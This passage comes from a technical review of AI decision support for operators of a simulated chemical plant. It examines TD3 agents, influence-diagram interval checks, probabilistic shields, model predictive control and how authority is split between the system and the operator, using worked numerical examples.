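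TD3 reduces this error by keeping two critics and using the lower estimate. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of each network, called a target network, so that the critics do not chase a moving goal. In its standard form, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The actor picks an action for the current state, and the algorithm adds random noise so that it tries different settings. It stores the state *s*, action *a*, reward *r* and next state *s′* in memory.
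2. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored steps, 100 in the original experiments.
3. For each one, the target actor π′ picks an action for the next state. The algorithm adds a small amount of noise ε, cut off at fixed limits: ã = π′(s′) + ε.
4. Both target critics rate that action, and the lower rating sets the goal for training: y = r + γ · min(Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã)).
5. Both critics adjust their weights to reduce the average of (y − Qᵢ(s, a))².
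6. After every second update of the critics, the actor adjusts its weights to raise Q₁(s, π(s)). Each target network then moves 0.5% of the way towards its current version.

For example, if the reward is −1, *γ* is 0.9 and the target critics give −8 and −10, the goal is −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10. The higher estimate would have given −8.2. If the next state ends the run, as a plant shutdown would, the goal is just the reward because there is no future value to add.

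A critic may also wrongly give a very high value to 5.63 m³/h and ordinary values to 5.6 and 5.7. The noise in step 3 flattens such peaks by averaging over nearby actions, which matters when a person is likely to type a rounded number. The delay in step 6 lets the critics improve before they are used to update the actor.

Taking the lower estimate can make the critics underestimate the value of actions. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this less of a problem than overestimation, because the actor avoids undervalued actions, so the error does not spread. Others have tried to correct the underestimation, for instance in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021).

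Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3 on seven simulated control tasks, most of them involving walking robots, with ten training runs each. TD3 matched or beat the other algorithms on every task, but the importance of each of its parts varied. Removing the lower-of-two rule cut a four-legged robot's average score from 4,185 to 850 but slightly raised a running robot's, from 9,533 to 9,793. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on TD3, notes that no method of this type has consistently outperformed the others. TD3 is therefore a reasonable choice for a chemical plant, but its results on robots cannot show that it works there.

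The CISC papers leave out parts of the algorithm. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give the goal in step 4 without the state and action that the critics rate. Abbas and colleagues, in their paper on the state of operators, include these but leave out the noise in step 3 and the update of the target networks. Both papers define the critic's error using the target network instead of the network in training, which is probably a notation error. They use *d* to mark the end of a run, whereas in the original paper it is the number of critic updates for each actor update.

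### Training only for abnormal states

A plant runs normally most of the time, so an agent that learns from all the plant's data trains mostly on states that an ordinary controller already handles. Specialization avoids this by limiting the agent to the states that a probabilistic model identifies as abnormal.

*Interpretable Hidden Markov Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hierarchical Framework for Predictive Maintenance* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2022) applied this to aircraft engines, using simulated NASA data in which each engine runs until it fails. A hidden Markov model infers the engine's health from its sensors and operating conditions. Once the model indicates that failure is near, the agent decides after each flight whether to keep the engine or replace it.

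The reward spreads the cost of replacement over the flights completed. Suppose a replacement costs 100, a failure costs another 1,000, and an engine would fail on flight 200. Replacing it after 50 flights gives a reward of −100/50 = −2, and replacing it after 199 gives about −0.5. Waiting for the failure gives −1,100/200 = −5.5. The agent therefore gets the highest reward by replacing the engine as late as it safely can. The NASA data don't include a cost of failure, so the researchers chose one by training a simpler agent with a range of values.

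Abbas and colleagues compared the specialized agent with four others. Two learned from the raw sensor data, and one of these also received the operating conditions. The other two received the probabilities from a hidden Markov model but trained on all flights. They report that the specialized agent outperformed all four and did about as well as earlier methods from other groups. Its advantage over those methods was that it provided a health state a maintenance engineer can inspect.

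In the formaldehyde plant, the influence diagram selects a separate agent for each type of fault, for the nitrogen flow, the pump power or the reactor's cooling water. Only one agent is active at a time. This makes the learning problem smaller, but a wrong diagnosis activates the wrong agent. In the second scenario, for example, the system's mistaken first diagnosis would activate the nitrogen agent, whose output cannot help, until the next diagnosis corrects the mistake.

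### Adding a correction to an expert's action

An agent can also learn a correction to an action that someone else has chosen, which is called residual learning:

combined action = expert's action + agent's correction

The expert may be a person, a written procedure or a conventional controller. If the procedure gives a nitrogen flow of 4.0 m³/h and the agent adds 1.6, the combined setting is 5.6 m³/h. (This split is invented. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe the agent's output as the complete setting, while Abbas and colleagues print the equations in residual form.)

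Training starts from behavior that already works. If the agent's correction is zero, the plant gets the expert's action, so early mistakes can be small. The expert also still contributes when the plant enters a state the agent has never encountered.

*Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023) combines residual learning with specialization. The expert was a PID controller, the standard type in industry, which adjusts a valve according to the size, duration and rate of change of the error. The agent learned to imitate the PID controller's recorded actions before training began and continued to imitate them in part throughout training.

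Training an agent to imitate an expert and then adding its output to the expert's can double the control action. If the expert set 4.0 m³/h and the agent copied it exactly, the total would be 8.0 m³/h. In this case the sum corrected itself because a PID controller responds to whatever error remains, so its contribution fell to zero once the agent was removing the error. A fixed value from a written procedure would not shrink, so an agent paired with one should learn only the difference between that value and the total needed.

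### Tests on a simulated chemical plant

Abbas and colleagues tested these ideas on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers use as a standard problem. It has 41 measurements and 12 controllers. The researchers replaced the controller for one feed valve and then cut the flow of that feed.

In the first experiment, the agent observed only the feed flow. It trained for 150 simulated runs on a disturbance of 65%, and the researchers then tested it on both that disturbance and one of 70%, which it had never met. They chose these sizes because they were close to the point of an emergency shutdown. The scores are average rewards over ten runs, so values closer to zero are better:

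| Controller | 65% disturbance | 70% disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| PID | −17.71 | −23.54 |
| Learned agent alone | −2.58 | −12.25 |
| Learned agent plus PID | −1.85 | −6.25 |

At 65%, the agent did almost as well alone as with the PID controller. At 70%, it could not return the flow to normal without the PID controller's correction. This is good evidence for keeping a conventional controller in reserve, though only for a disturbance slightly larger than the one in training. The scores also exclude the start of each run, when the combined controllers were still adjusting to each other.

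In the remaining experiments, the agent received all 41 measurements. An agent specialized for the plant's abnormal state learned a good policy in 50 runs, while an agent without specialization failed to learn one in 250. To find the abnormal state, the researchers sorted the plant's data into four hidden states and calculated the average future reward in each. The average was between 1 and 8 in three states and −26 in the fourth, so the specialized agent trained and acted only in the fourth.

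The last experiment compared 14 controllers at the 65% disturbance, including these:

| Controller | Average reward |
|---|---|
| PID | −14,942 ± 323 |
| TD3 in all states | −20,702 ± 6,008 |
| TD3 plus PID in all states | −21,845 ± 8,230 |
| TD3 in abnormal states, PID otherwise | −14,364 ± 348 |
| TD3 plus PID in abnormal states, PID otherwise | −14,342 ± 334 |
| The same, with imitation of the PID controller | −14,274 ± 350 |

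Specialization accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It cut TD3's loss by 31%, partly because the agent no longer had to learn normal operation, which the PID controller handled. Adding the PID controller's action in abnormal states gained only another 22 points, far less than the variation between runs. The best combination outperformed the PID controller by about 4.5%. All of the agents were trained from the same random seed, so the experiment cannot show whether the specialized versions would rank in the same order if they were trained again.

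Mietkiewicz and colleagues cite this work as their reason for using a similar structure in the formaldehyde plant. But a result for one feed valve in a different simulated plant is little evidence of how good the nitrogen, pump and cooling agents are. When Abbas and colleagues analysed the experiment with participants, they treated the agent's suggestions as "ideally optimal" and measured errors as deviations from them. In support, they note that larger deviations went with worse outcomes. Mediocre advice could produce the same pattern, since a participant who is losing control of the plant is likely both to depart from the suggestions and to end badly.

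A more direct test would be to run each agent on the simulator without a person and compare it with a simple alternative, such as the midpoint of the diagram's range. In the first scenario, the midpoint is 5.5 m³/h, almost the same as the agent's 5.6.

### A policy learned from a digital twin

Operators cannot let an agent learn by trial and error on a working plant. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training the agent on a fixed set of data, which may come from a digital twin, a simulation that engineers have adjusted to match a particular plant. Yunus, Jalla and colleagues used this method for a large wastewater plant in the southeastern United States in *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* (2026). The plant's digesters are tanks in which microbes turn sludge into biogas. Feeding them more sludge produces more gas,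 but too much can make the contents acidic and stop the process.

Each day, the policy sets the amount of sludge and the combined amount of grease and food waste to feed the digester. Its state has eight variables, including acidity, temperature and the share of solids, all scaled to a common range. The main part of the reward is the day's biogas, also scaled, minus a penalty of 2 if the digester's chemistry leaves its safe range. The researchers trained the policy on 2.7 years of simulated operation with batch-constrained Q-learning, a method that keeps the policy close to actions already in the data.

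The researchers treated every day of training as the end of a run, so the critics' target was that day's reward with no future value. They did this to stop the twin's errors from building up over time, but it removes much of the point of reinforcement learning, because the policy could not learn from its reward that heavy feeding today may cause trouble next week. In a separate seven-day simulation, the policy still kept the digester within its safe limits.

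In a simulated year that the researchers had held back from training, the policy raised biogas production by 0.35%. They then estimated what it would have achieved over a year of the real plant's records, without ever controlling the plant. The twin's estimate for the policy was 39% above what the plant had really produced, so they scaled it down using the observed gap between twin and plant. They did the same for the operators' recorded decisions, for a set of rules, and for a "greedy" policy that maximized each day's gas:

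| Feeding decisions | Biogas in the twin (m³/day) | After correction (m³/day) | Probability of beating the plant's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' recorded decisions | 13,372 | 9,850 | 53.5% |
| Learned policy | 13,307 | 9,802 | 52.4% |
| Rules | 13,496 | 9,941 | 55.9% |
| Greedy policy | 17,236 | 12,697 | 88.1% |

The learned policy did slightly worse than the operators when both were estimated the same way. The estimate for the learned policy was 2.7% above the 9,547 m³ a day that the plant actually produced. The estimate for the operators' own decisions was 3.2% above actual production, and that 3.2% can only be an error in the correction. The greedy policy produced the most gas, but its feed rates swung too sharply for real equipment, and it pushed the digester towards instability.

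The policy also depended heavily on fixed external limits, which changed 87.7% of its daily commands, mostly by raising the grease and food waste to a required minimum. Yunus and colleagues reasonably conclude from their results that the method is feasible but has no demonstrated benefit in production. They cite a 2026 paper by Gil and colleagues that goes further, with a learned controller in an industrial photobioreactor, a vessel for growing microorganisms in light.

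### Where a learned controller can fail

Even after careful calibration, the simulator in the wastewater study predicted too much gas. The real plant produced about 64% of the predicted amount in winter and 84% in summer, so a single correction factor would not fix the error. The formaldehyde agents worked with participants on a simulated plant, where this kind of error cannot appear. Researchers could imitate it by changing the simulator after training, for instance by making a valve respond more slowly, and then check whether the agents' advice still works.

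A neural network produces a number for any input, even one unlike its training data, and doesn't indicate when that number is unreliable. In the wastewater plant, the share of solids was outside the range of the training data on 97.3% of days. An operator could cause the same problem in the formaldehyde plant by trying an unusual combination of settings before turning to the system for help. A simple safeguard is to compare each reading with its range in the training data and withhold the network's exact number when the reading is outside that range.

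That check would miss a stuck sensor, which can mislead both the agent and the influence diagram. If the pressure reading sticks at 101,000 Pa, the state describes a steady tank with slightly low pressure, so the agent may keep recommending extra nitrogen while the real pressure rises. Yunus and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed instant, noise-free measurements, although laboratory results in a real plant arrive late and contain errors. Training with delayed, noisy and stuck readings would prepare an agent for some of these faults.

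The reward can also encourage a dangerous policy. Suppose one nitrogen flow keeps the pressure 200 Pa from its set point for ten steps, for a total reward of −2,000. A second flow keeps it 100 Pa away, for a total of −1,000, but in 1% of runs the tank implodes and the error is 5,000 Pa for all ten steps, for a total of −50,000. The second flow averages 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−50,000) = −1,490, so the agent would learn to prefer it. If an implosion ended the run after one step, the later errors would not count and the second flow would score even higher. Over the full ten steps, an extra penalty of 100,000 for an implosion would lower its average to −2,490, and the agent would prefer the first flow. The engine and wastewater studies both include a penalty of this kind, but the reward printed for the formaldehyde plant does not.

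That reward also does not account for the time a person takes to act. The agent calculates a setting for the current state, but the operator has to read it, decide whether to accept it and type it in. By then, the right setting may have changed. In a tank with only 10 m³ of gas, the pressure falls by about 670 Pa in the first minute without nitrogen, which is nearly half the width of the safe band. Training could include this delay by keeping the old setting in place for a random period, such as 30 to 90 seconds, before the new one takes effect. A small penalty for changing the recommendation would also help, because an operator cannot follow a setting that changes every few seconds.

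## Combining the two models into one recommendation

In 2023, Mietkiewicz and colleagues published an algorithm that combines the two models into a single recommendation for the operator, and they revised it in 2024. Both versions end with the interval check, which determines whether the operator sees the learned controller's exact number or the influence diagram's range.

### The algorithm step by step

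The 2024 version works like this:

1. Enter the plant's current readings and settings in the diagram.
2. Look for a fault, using conflict analysis. If there is none, advise the operator to keep monitoring the plant, and stop.
3. If there is a fault, enter it in the diagram as a fact.
4. For each decision, find the option with the highest expected utility. If this is the default, such as leaving automatic control on, ignore it. Otherwise, add it to the list of recommended actions.
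5. If a recommended action is a range *I*, call the agent for that setting, which returns a value *a*.
6. If *a* lies in *I*, show *a*. Otherwise, show *I*.

Step 4 keeps the advice short by showing the operator only the settings that need to change. A written procedure also includes troubleshooting and monitoring, which the system leaves out.

The algorithm goes through the decisions one at a time, which works only if each comparison takes the other decisions into account. If automatic control fails and the nitrogen set point is too low, switching to manual mode and raising the set point help only when done together. A program that tested each change alone would reject both. The CISC software evidently avoids this problem, because its advice for the first scenario includes both changes, but the printed algorithm does not show how.

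In the 2023 version, Mietkiewicz and colleagues started from the written procedures. The diagram selected the procedure for the detected fault or, if there were several faults, the one with the highest expected utility. The system then removed the troubleshooting steps and filled in the values. The 2024 version builds its list of actions from the diagram's decisions and has no separate rule for several faults.

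### The first scenario with two different numbers

In the first scenario, the system diagnoses a failed control valve from the low nitrogen flow under automatic control. With this fault entered, the influence diagram gives the highest utility to switching to manual mode and setting the flow between 4 and 7 m³/h. The nitrogen agent returns 5.6 m³/h, which is within that range. The operator sees the fault, its possible consequences, and instructions to switch to manual mode and set the flow to 5.6 m³/h.

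This advice appears in a suggestion box on the support panel. Abbas and colleagues explain that participants who agreed with a suggestion clicked to acknowledge it before following it, and that the acknowledgement box blinked whenever the suggestion changed.

If the agent had returned 7.8, the diagnosis and the advice to use manual mode would be the same, but the operator would see "4–7 m³/h" instead of an exact number. In the published design, the operator does not see the rejected value or learn that the two models gave conflicting results.

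The gas law from the tank model gives an idea of what each setting would do. Suppose the tank holds 10 m³ of gas at 100,000 Pa, the pump removes 4 m³ of liquid an hour, and the normal pressure is 101,300 Pa. The tank is then short of about 0.13 m³ of nitrogen, measured at normal pressure. Any flow above 4 m³/h makes up the shortage, and if the operator leaves the flow unchanged, it eventually pushes the pressure past the top of the safe band at 102,600 Pa:

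| Nitrogen flow (m³/h) | Time to reach normal pressure | Time to pass the top of the safe band |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | effectively never | effectively never |
| 4.5 | 15 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 5.6 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 7.0 | 2.6 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 7.8 | 2.0 minutes | 4.1 minutes |

In this tank, 7.8 would be a reasonable setting for an operator who lowered it after two minutes. The check rejects it and accepts 4.0, which would leave the pressure about where it was. The limit at 7 is also abrupt. A flow of 6.9 would take the pressure out of the safe band after 5.4 minutes and a flow of 7.1 after 5.1 minutes, but only 6.9 could appear on the screen.

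An operator who sees only the range has to choose a number from it without knowing that the low end barely helps. Showing the midpoint, 5.5, as a fallback would solve this. The system could also report when the agent's value falls outside the range, since this may mean that the agent is in an unfamiliar state or that the diagram has identified the wrong fault. In either case, the operator has good reason to check the tank before entering a value.

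The agent's recommendation can also move in and out of the diagram's range. Abbas and colleagues report that their reactor agent's settings followed a wave, with "constant and abrupt input changes". Suppose the suggested cooling temperature swings between 38°C and 46°C while the diagram recommends 35–45°C (invented figures). The exact number would disappear at the top of every wave, and the box would blink each time. The system could avoid this by removing the number only after the agent's value had stayed outside the range for, say, 20 seconds.

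### What the range means

The interval check guarantees that any exact number on the screen lies in the range with the highest expected utility in the influence diagram. This is a useful limit on a badly trained agent. In the first scenario, the screen could never show a recommendation from the agent for a flow of 0 or 20 m³/h.

The check does not limit the risk of an accident. If the best option has an expected loss of $300,000 and the next best has one of $500,000, the diagram recommends the first, and the check accepts any number in its range. The operator would see a precise value and might not realize that all the options were poor.

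The range also does not measure statistical confidence, although Abbas and colleagues call it the diagram's "confidence interval". A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and it normally narrows as data accumulate. The limits of 4 and 7 m³/h come from how the modeller divided the flow into intervals, so data from more upsets would not change them. Abbas and colleagues attribute the range to this division in the same paragraph of their preprint that uses the term.

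The choice of intervals can decide whether the agent's value passes the check. In their 2023 example, Mietkiewicz and colleagues divided the nitrogen flow into intervals of 1 m³/h, from 0–1 to 6–7. The agent's 5.6 in the first scenario passes with the range of 4–7, but it would have failed if the diagram had used those narrower intervals and recommended 4–5. Wider intervals make the two models agree more often, but they also make the check less strict.

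The researchers could produce a statistically meaningful range by drawing 1,000 combinations of gas volume, pressure and pump flow that fit the current readings, calculating the best nitrogen flow for each, and keeping the middle 95% of the results. This range would be wider when the readings were less certain. Whether it contained the best flow would still depend on the diagnosis, because a calculation for a failed valve gives the wrong flow when the supply has failed.

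### When the diagnosis is wrong

The second scenario begins with such a mistake. The system diagnoses a control valve fault when the primary nitrogen supply has failed. If the nitrogen agent returned 5.6 at this point, the value would pass the check because both models' outputs would be based on the same wrong diagnosis.

Ten seconds later, the system detects a new conflict between the flow and its set point, corrects the diagnosis, and recommends the backup supply. During the two minutes before the backup starts, the diagram puts the nitrogen flow at 0–1.5 m³/h. The diagram recommends a lower range of pump power to slow the fall in pressure, and the pump agent supplies the exact value. Once the pressure is back in its target range, the system advises the operator to return the pump to automatic control.

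In the tank with 10 m³ of gas, the pressure would fall by only about 110 Pa in ten seconds without nitrogen. The wait for the backup matters more, because in two minutes without nitrogen the pressure would fall by about 1,330 Pa at the normal pump flow and 670 Pa at half that flow.

However, the correction may take longer than ten seconds. Elsewhere in the 2024 paper, Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the second conflict arises if the problem continues after a return to automatic mode. If so, the system cannot correct itself until the operator has acted on the first diagnosis. If that took the operator a minute, the pressure would fall by about 670 Pa before the right advice appeared.

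Step 3 of the algorithm makes such mistakes more costly than they need to be. By entering one fault as a fact, it discards the probability of the others. Suppose the first readings leave a 60% chance that the control valve has failed and a 40% chance that the supply has. With invented losses, the choice looks like this:

| Advice | Loss if the valve has failed | Loss if the supply has failed | Expected loss |
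|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the nitrogen | $2,000 | $40,000 | $17,200 |
| Adjust the nitrogen and slow the pump | $5,000 | $12,000 | $7,800 |

A system that treats the valve failure as certain recommends adjusting only the nitrogen, because $2,000 is less than $5,000. A system that keeps both probabilities also recommends slowing the pump, which reduces production slightly but protects the tank if the first diagnosis is wrong. Influence diagrams can make this calculation without any new theory, and the result would give the operator useful advice while the two faults look the same.

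The interval check is also less valuable because the two models share sources of error, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Both use the same sensor data, and the diagram's diagnosis determines which agent to call. If each model were wrong 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong together 0.25% of the time. If half of each model's errors came from these shared causes, both would be wrong about 2.6% of the time, roughly ten times as often.

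### Money and set-point error

The two models also have different objectives. The diagram minimizes expected cost in dollars, which determines the range. The agent then determines the number within that range by minimizing the distance from the set points.

This often makes no difference. If every flow in the recommended range keeps the pressure in the safe band, they all cost about the same, and the agent may as well choose the one closest to the set point.

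The diagram's inability to distinguish flows within a range matters when those flows carry different risks. Suppose the tank has little gas left and its pressure is near the danger threshold. A flow of 5.0 m³/h would give an average pressure error of 300 Pa and a 0.3% chance of implosion. A flow of 6.5 m³/h would overshoot, raising the average error to 400 Pa but cutting the chance of implosion to 0.1%. The agent chooses 5.0, which has the smaller error. If an implosion costs $1 million, the expected loss is $3,000 at 5.0 and $1,000 at 6.5, so the diagram would favor 6.5 if it distinguished the two flows. Because both lie between 4 and 7, the check passes the agent's choice.

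If the company decided that an implosion would cost $10 million, the gap between the two flows would grow from $2,000 to $20,000. The new cost could change the diagram's range, but it would not affect the agent, because its reward doesn't include money. Engineers who update the costs would also have to retrain the agents, or at least check that the old numbers still make sense.

One solution is to train the agent on the diagram's costs. Another is to narrow the intervals where the risk changes quickly, such as near the danger threshold, and leave them wide elsewhere. A third is to test the exact number before showing it, by forecasting the next ten minutes with the plant's equations and comparing the expected cost at that setting with the cost at the midpoint of the range. This test needs no retraining and would catch the mistake in the example.

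### Shields and their guarantees

Other methods of limiting a learned controller make different promises:

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Interval check | The right diagnosis and suitable intervals | Any number on the screen lies in the recommended range |
| Probabilistic shield | An accurate model of each action's risk | The risk of each action stays within a set multiple of the lowest available risk |
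| Constrained reinforcement learning | A simulator that matches the plant, and successful training | The average cost over many runs stays below a limit |
| Model predictive control | An accurate model and a plan that satisfies the limits | The predicted path of the plant stays within its limits |

A shield is a program that replaces a learned agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. The original kind blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however small the chance. In the methanol tank, that could rule out every flow. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a more tolerant version. Mietkiewicz and colleagues cite the 2020 conference paper on this work as an example of using a probabilistic model with reinforcement learning.

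The probabilistic shield first calculates the risk of each action, which is the chance of eventually reaching a bad state if every later action is as safe as possible. It then allows an action *a* if:

δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action

The designer chooses δ between 0, which blocks nothing, and 1, which allows only the safest actions. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the diagram could compare three ranges of nitrogen flow, with invented risks:

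| Nitrogen flow (m³/h) | Risk of an accident | Shield | Interval check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 0.5% | blocks | rejects |
| 4–7 | 0.2% | allows | accepts |
| 7–9 | 0.3% | allows | rejects |

The shield would allow the agent's 7.8, because its risk is less than twice the lowest available. The interval check rejects 7.8 because it falls in the 7–9 range, which is nearly as safe as the best range but is not the best. In principle, a shield suits the division of labour in the CISC design better, because the probabilistic model would rule out dangerous settings and leave the agent to choose among the rest.

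A shield can also protect the agent during training, whereas the CISC check only filters what the operator sees. In tests on Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, Jansen and colleagues found that shielded agents performed better and learned from far fewer attempts. They kept the calculation manageable by modelling only the parts of the problem that affect safety.

However, the limit is relative to the safest available action. If that action carries a 10% risk because the plant has deteriorated, a shield with δ at 0.5 allows actions with a risk of 20%. Small risks also accumulate. If an operator follows seven suggestions during an upset and each adds a 0.5% chance of an accident, the total is about 3.4%, although each suggestion looked acceptable when it appeared.

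*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem has no perfect solution. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.) Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two situations. In each, one action is safe and the other always causes an accident. The overall risk of an accident must not exceed 50%. An agent that takes the dangerous action in only one of the situations meets this limit, but an agent that takes it in both always has an accident. The shield has information only about the situation that occurred, so it cannot distinguish these two agents. It must either block some agents that meet the limit or let through some that do not.

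Heck and colleagues therefore offer three compromises. For an "optimistic" shield, they assume that the agent is otherwise as safe as possible. The shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken and allows only the safest actions once the total reaches the limit. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions in their experiments, but its safety guarantee is weak. For a "pessimistic" shield, they assume the worst about situations not seen before. Its guarantee is strong, but it blocked as much as the original kind. A third type starts with strict rules and relaxes them using logs of past situations and actions. It keeps the strong guarantee and blocks less, but it can require a lot of data.

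Control rooms could use a running total of risk. The CISC diagram forecasts ten minutes ahead but does not add up the risk of the suggestions it has already made. A shield that kept this total could become stricter as an upset went on.

All these guarantees hold only within the assumed model. In the second scenario, if the shield's model indicated that the control valve had failed, the shield would allow a nitrogen flow of 5.6 m³/h, just as the interval check does. Two papers address cases where the model's probabilities are unknown in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from a learned model, while Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapt shielding to training on a fixed dataset. An operating plant is such a case, because its faults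 are rare and their exact probabilities are unknown.

A shield that only accepts or rejects actions assumes that the readings are correct, which is a problem when they are faulty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) takes noisy readings into account and shifts the agent towards actions that are more likely to be safe. Suppose an agent chooses one action 60% of the time, with a 50% chance that it is safe, and another 40% of the time, with a 90% chance that it is safe. Multiplying each pair gives 0.30 and 0.36, so after rescaling the agent would choose the second action about 55% of the time. The CISC agents always return a single value, so they have no action probabilities to reweight. The method could still give the operator the probability that the suggested setting is safe, which would be more informative than a pass or a fail.

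### Constrained learning and predictive control

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into the training itself. The agent collects as much reward as it can while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of implosions, below a limit on average:

maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

A common method subtracts a penalty for each unit of cost and raises the penalty whenever the average cost exceeds *d*. With this method, the CISC group would not have to choose a fixed penalty for implosions by hand. But an agent can keep the average within the limit and still fail often in difficult upsets. If the limit is one implosion in 100 runs, an agent can meet it by having no implosions in 90% of upsets, even if an operator who faced one of the remaining upsets would have a 10% chance of an implosion.

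The agent may also break the limit many times before it learns to stay within it. Yamagata (2024) describes exploration and safety as conflicting aims, because an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn. This does no harm on a simulator, and the trained agent at least takes accidents into account. The company would still want a check on the agent's output, since the limit does not apply to individual suggestions.

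At each step, model predictive control uses a model of the plant, rather than a learned policy, to plan a series of settings that minimizes an objective function while keeping every variable within its limits. It applies the first setting, takes new readings and plans again. If the model is accurate and such a plan exists, the predicted path stays within the limits. Robust versions extend this guarantee to disturbances up to a stated size.

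For the methanol tank, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The flow has to replace the 4 m³ of liquid that leaves each hour and make up the shortage of 0.128 m³. To restore normal pressure in five minutes, or one twelfth of an hour, it must be:

4 + 0.128 × 12 ≈ 5.5 m³/h

This is almost the same as the agent's 5.6, although the comparison depends on the volume and pressure chosen for the example. Unlike with the agent, an operator could see the reasons for the result, including how much nitrogen was missing and how long the correction would take, and could ask for a faster or slower recovery. The system may therefore not need a learned controller for the nitrogen faults.

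Predictive control is harder for the reactor because it would need a model of the reactions and heat flows that was both accurate and fast enough to run repeatedly during an alarm flood. A learned agent needs the simulator only for training and then returns a number almost at once, so it is more likely to be worth having here. It is still unknown whether the agents' exact numbers helped the participants in either case, because no group in the CISC trial used the influence diagram without the agents.

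## Dividing the decision between system and operator

A recommendation has no effect on the plant until the operator acts on it, so the operator is the last safeguard against bad advice. How well this safeguard works depends on how much time is left and whether the operator can still judge the advice.

### The suggestion box and the full procedure

Mietkiewicz and colleagues divided the support panel into four parts: the alarm list at the top left, the full procedures at the top right, a production graph at the bottom left and the suggestion box at the bottom right. The box shows the suspected cause, a shortened procedure, the value or range to enter, and a blinking acknowledgement button. According to Abbas and colleagues, the box can name the cause before the first alarm.

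To use a full procedure, the operator clicks on the alarm and works through troubleshooting, control actions and an evaluation of the result. The suggestion box shows only the control actions.

The time this saves can be valuable. Suppose the nitrogen stops in a tank that holds 10 m³ of gas at 101,300 Pa, while the pump keeps running normally. An operator who needs three minutes for the full procedure (an invented figure) would act when the pressure had fallen to about 99,300 Pa. One who needs 30 seconds for the box would act at about 101,000 Pa. The difference of about 1,700 Pa is more than a third of the drop from the starting pressure to the danger threshold of 96,800 Pa.

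Leaving out troubleshooting is reasonable if the diagram has identified the right fault, but troubleshooting is also when an operator might notice that no listed fault fits. Leaving out the evaluation is harder to justify, because checking the pressure takes only a glance and can expose a wrong diagnosis. The box could restore the evaluation with one line: "Pressure should rise within a minute. If it does not, suspect the nitrogen supply."

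Mietkiewicz and colleagues also propose a "what if" display, an idea from research on nuclear power plants, which would show the likely consequences of following the system's advice. The influence diagram could supply these forecasts. For a low nitrogen flow with an uncertain cause, such a display could compare the pressure one minute after each action. The figures below come from the gas law, for a tank with 10 m³ of gas at 100,000 Pa:

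| Action | If the control valve has failed | If the nitrogen supply has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Set the nitrogen to 5.6 m³/h by hand | 100,300 Pa | 99,300 Pa |
| Do the same and halve the pump's flow | 100,600 Pa | 99,700 Pa |

Slowing the pump raises the pressure in both cases, and within a minute the direction of the pressure shows which fault has occurred. The display would have to take these numbers from the equation, because the diagram's intervals are too wide. Its safe band alone covers 1,400 Pa, more than the pressure difference between the two faults.

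The same model could also show how close each alarm is, when an event might happen and how likely it is. Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that showing all of this would overload the operator. One compromise is to show the forecast for the recommended action and keep the rest available on request.

However, the people who most need extra information may not ask for it. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) studied people who used AI help to choose exercise prescriptions. Participants who scored low on a measure of how much they enjoy thinking were unlikely to request optional help, while high scorers were more than twice as eager to request it. So the line on what the pressure should do next belongs in the box itself.

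### Five ways to divide authority

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) described automation on a ten-level scale that runs from no assistance to full autonomy. They applied it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The CISC system automates most of the first two and suggests a single action for the third, so the operator may contribute little independently even though they carry out every action.

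Abbas and colleagues draw on interviews with operators, industry experts and decision-makers to identify five possible uses for their system. The trial tested only advice to the operator.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training aid | Mistakes on a simulator do no harm | Trainees may learn to follow the box without learning to diagnose faults |
| Advice to the operator | The person at the controls judges each action | Reading and checking the advice adds work during an upset |
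| Advice to a supervisor | The operator has less to read | The supervisor has to pass on decisions, which takes time |
| Checking the operator's actions | The operator keeps practising diagnosis | A correct but unusual action may set off a warning |
| Automatic action after approval | The system can make fast, frequent adjustments | Approval may become a habit |

As a training aid, the system would let new operators concentrate on the shortened procedures, and Abbas and colleagues expect these operators to generalize later by intuition. But in studies reviewed by Buçinca and colleagues, people who received a recommendation with an explanation did not seem to learn the task from it, and some became more confident without good reason.

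Buçinca and colleagues tried to solve this problem by using reinforcement learning to choose among four kinds of assistance, based on factors such as how certain the AI was and how much the person seemed to know. In experiments with 316 and 964 participants, the policy trained for accuracy led to more accurate decisions than any other kind of support. The policy trained for learning had a weaker effect. It taught people more than the accuracy policy did only in the first experiment, and only if they scored low on enjoying thinking.

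These results come from prescribing exercise, which is less urgent than responding to falling tank pressure, so they may not carry over to an upset. They are more relevant to training, where there is time to learn. A training version of the suggestion box could show the evidence for a fault and let the trainee choose a nitrogen flow before revealing the suggested range of 4–7 m³/h.

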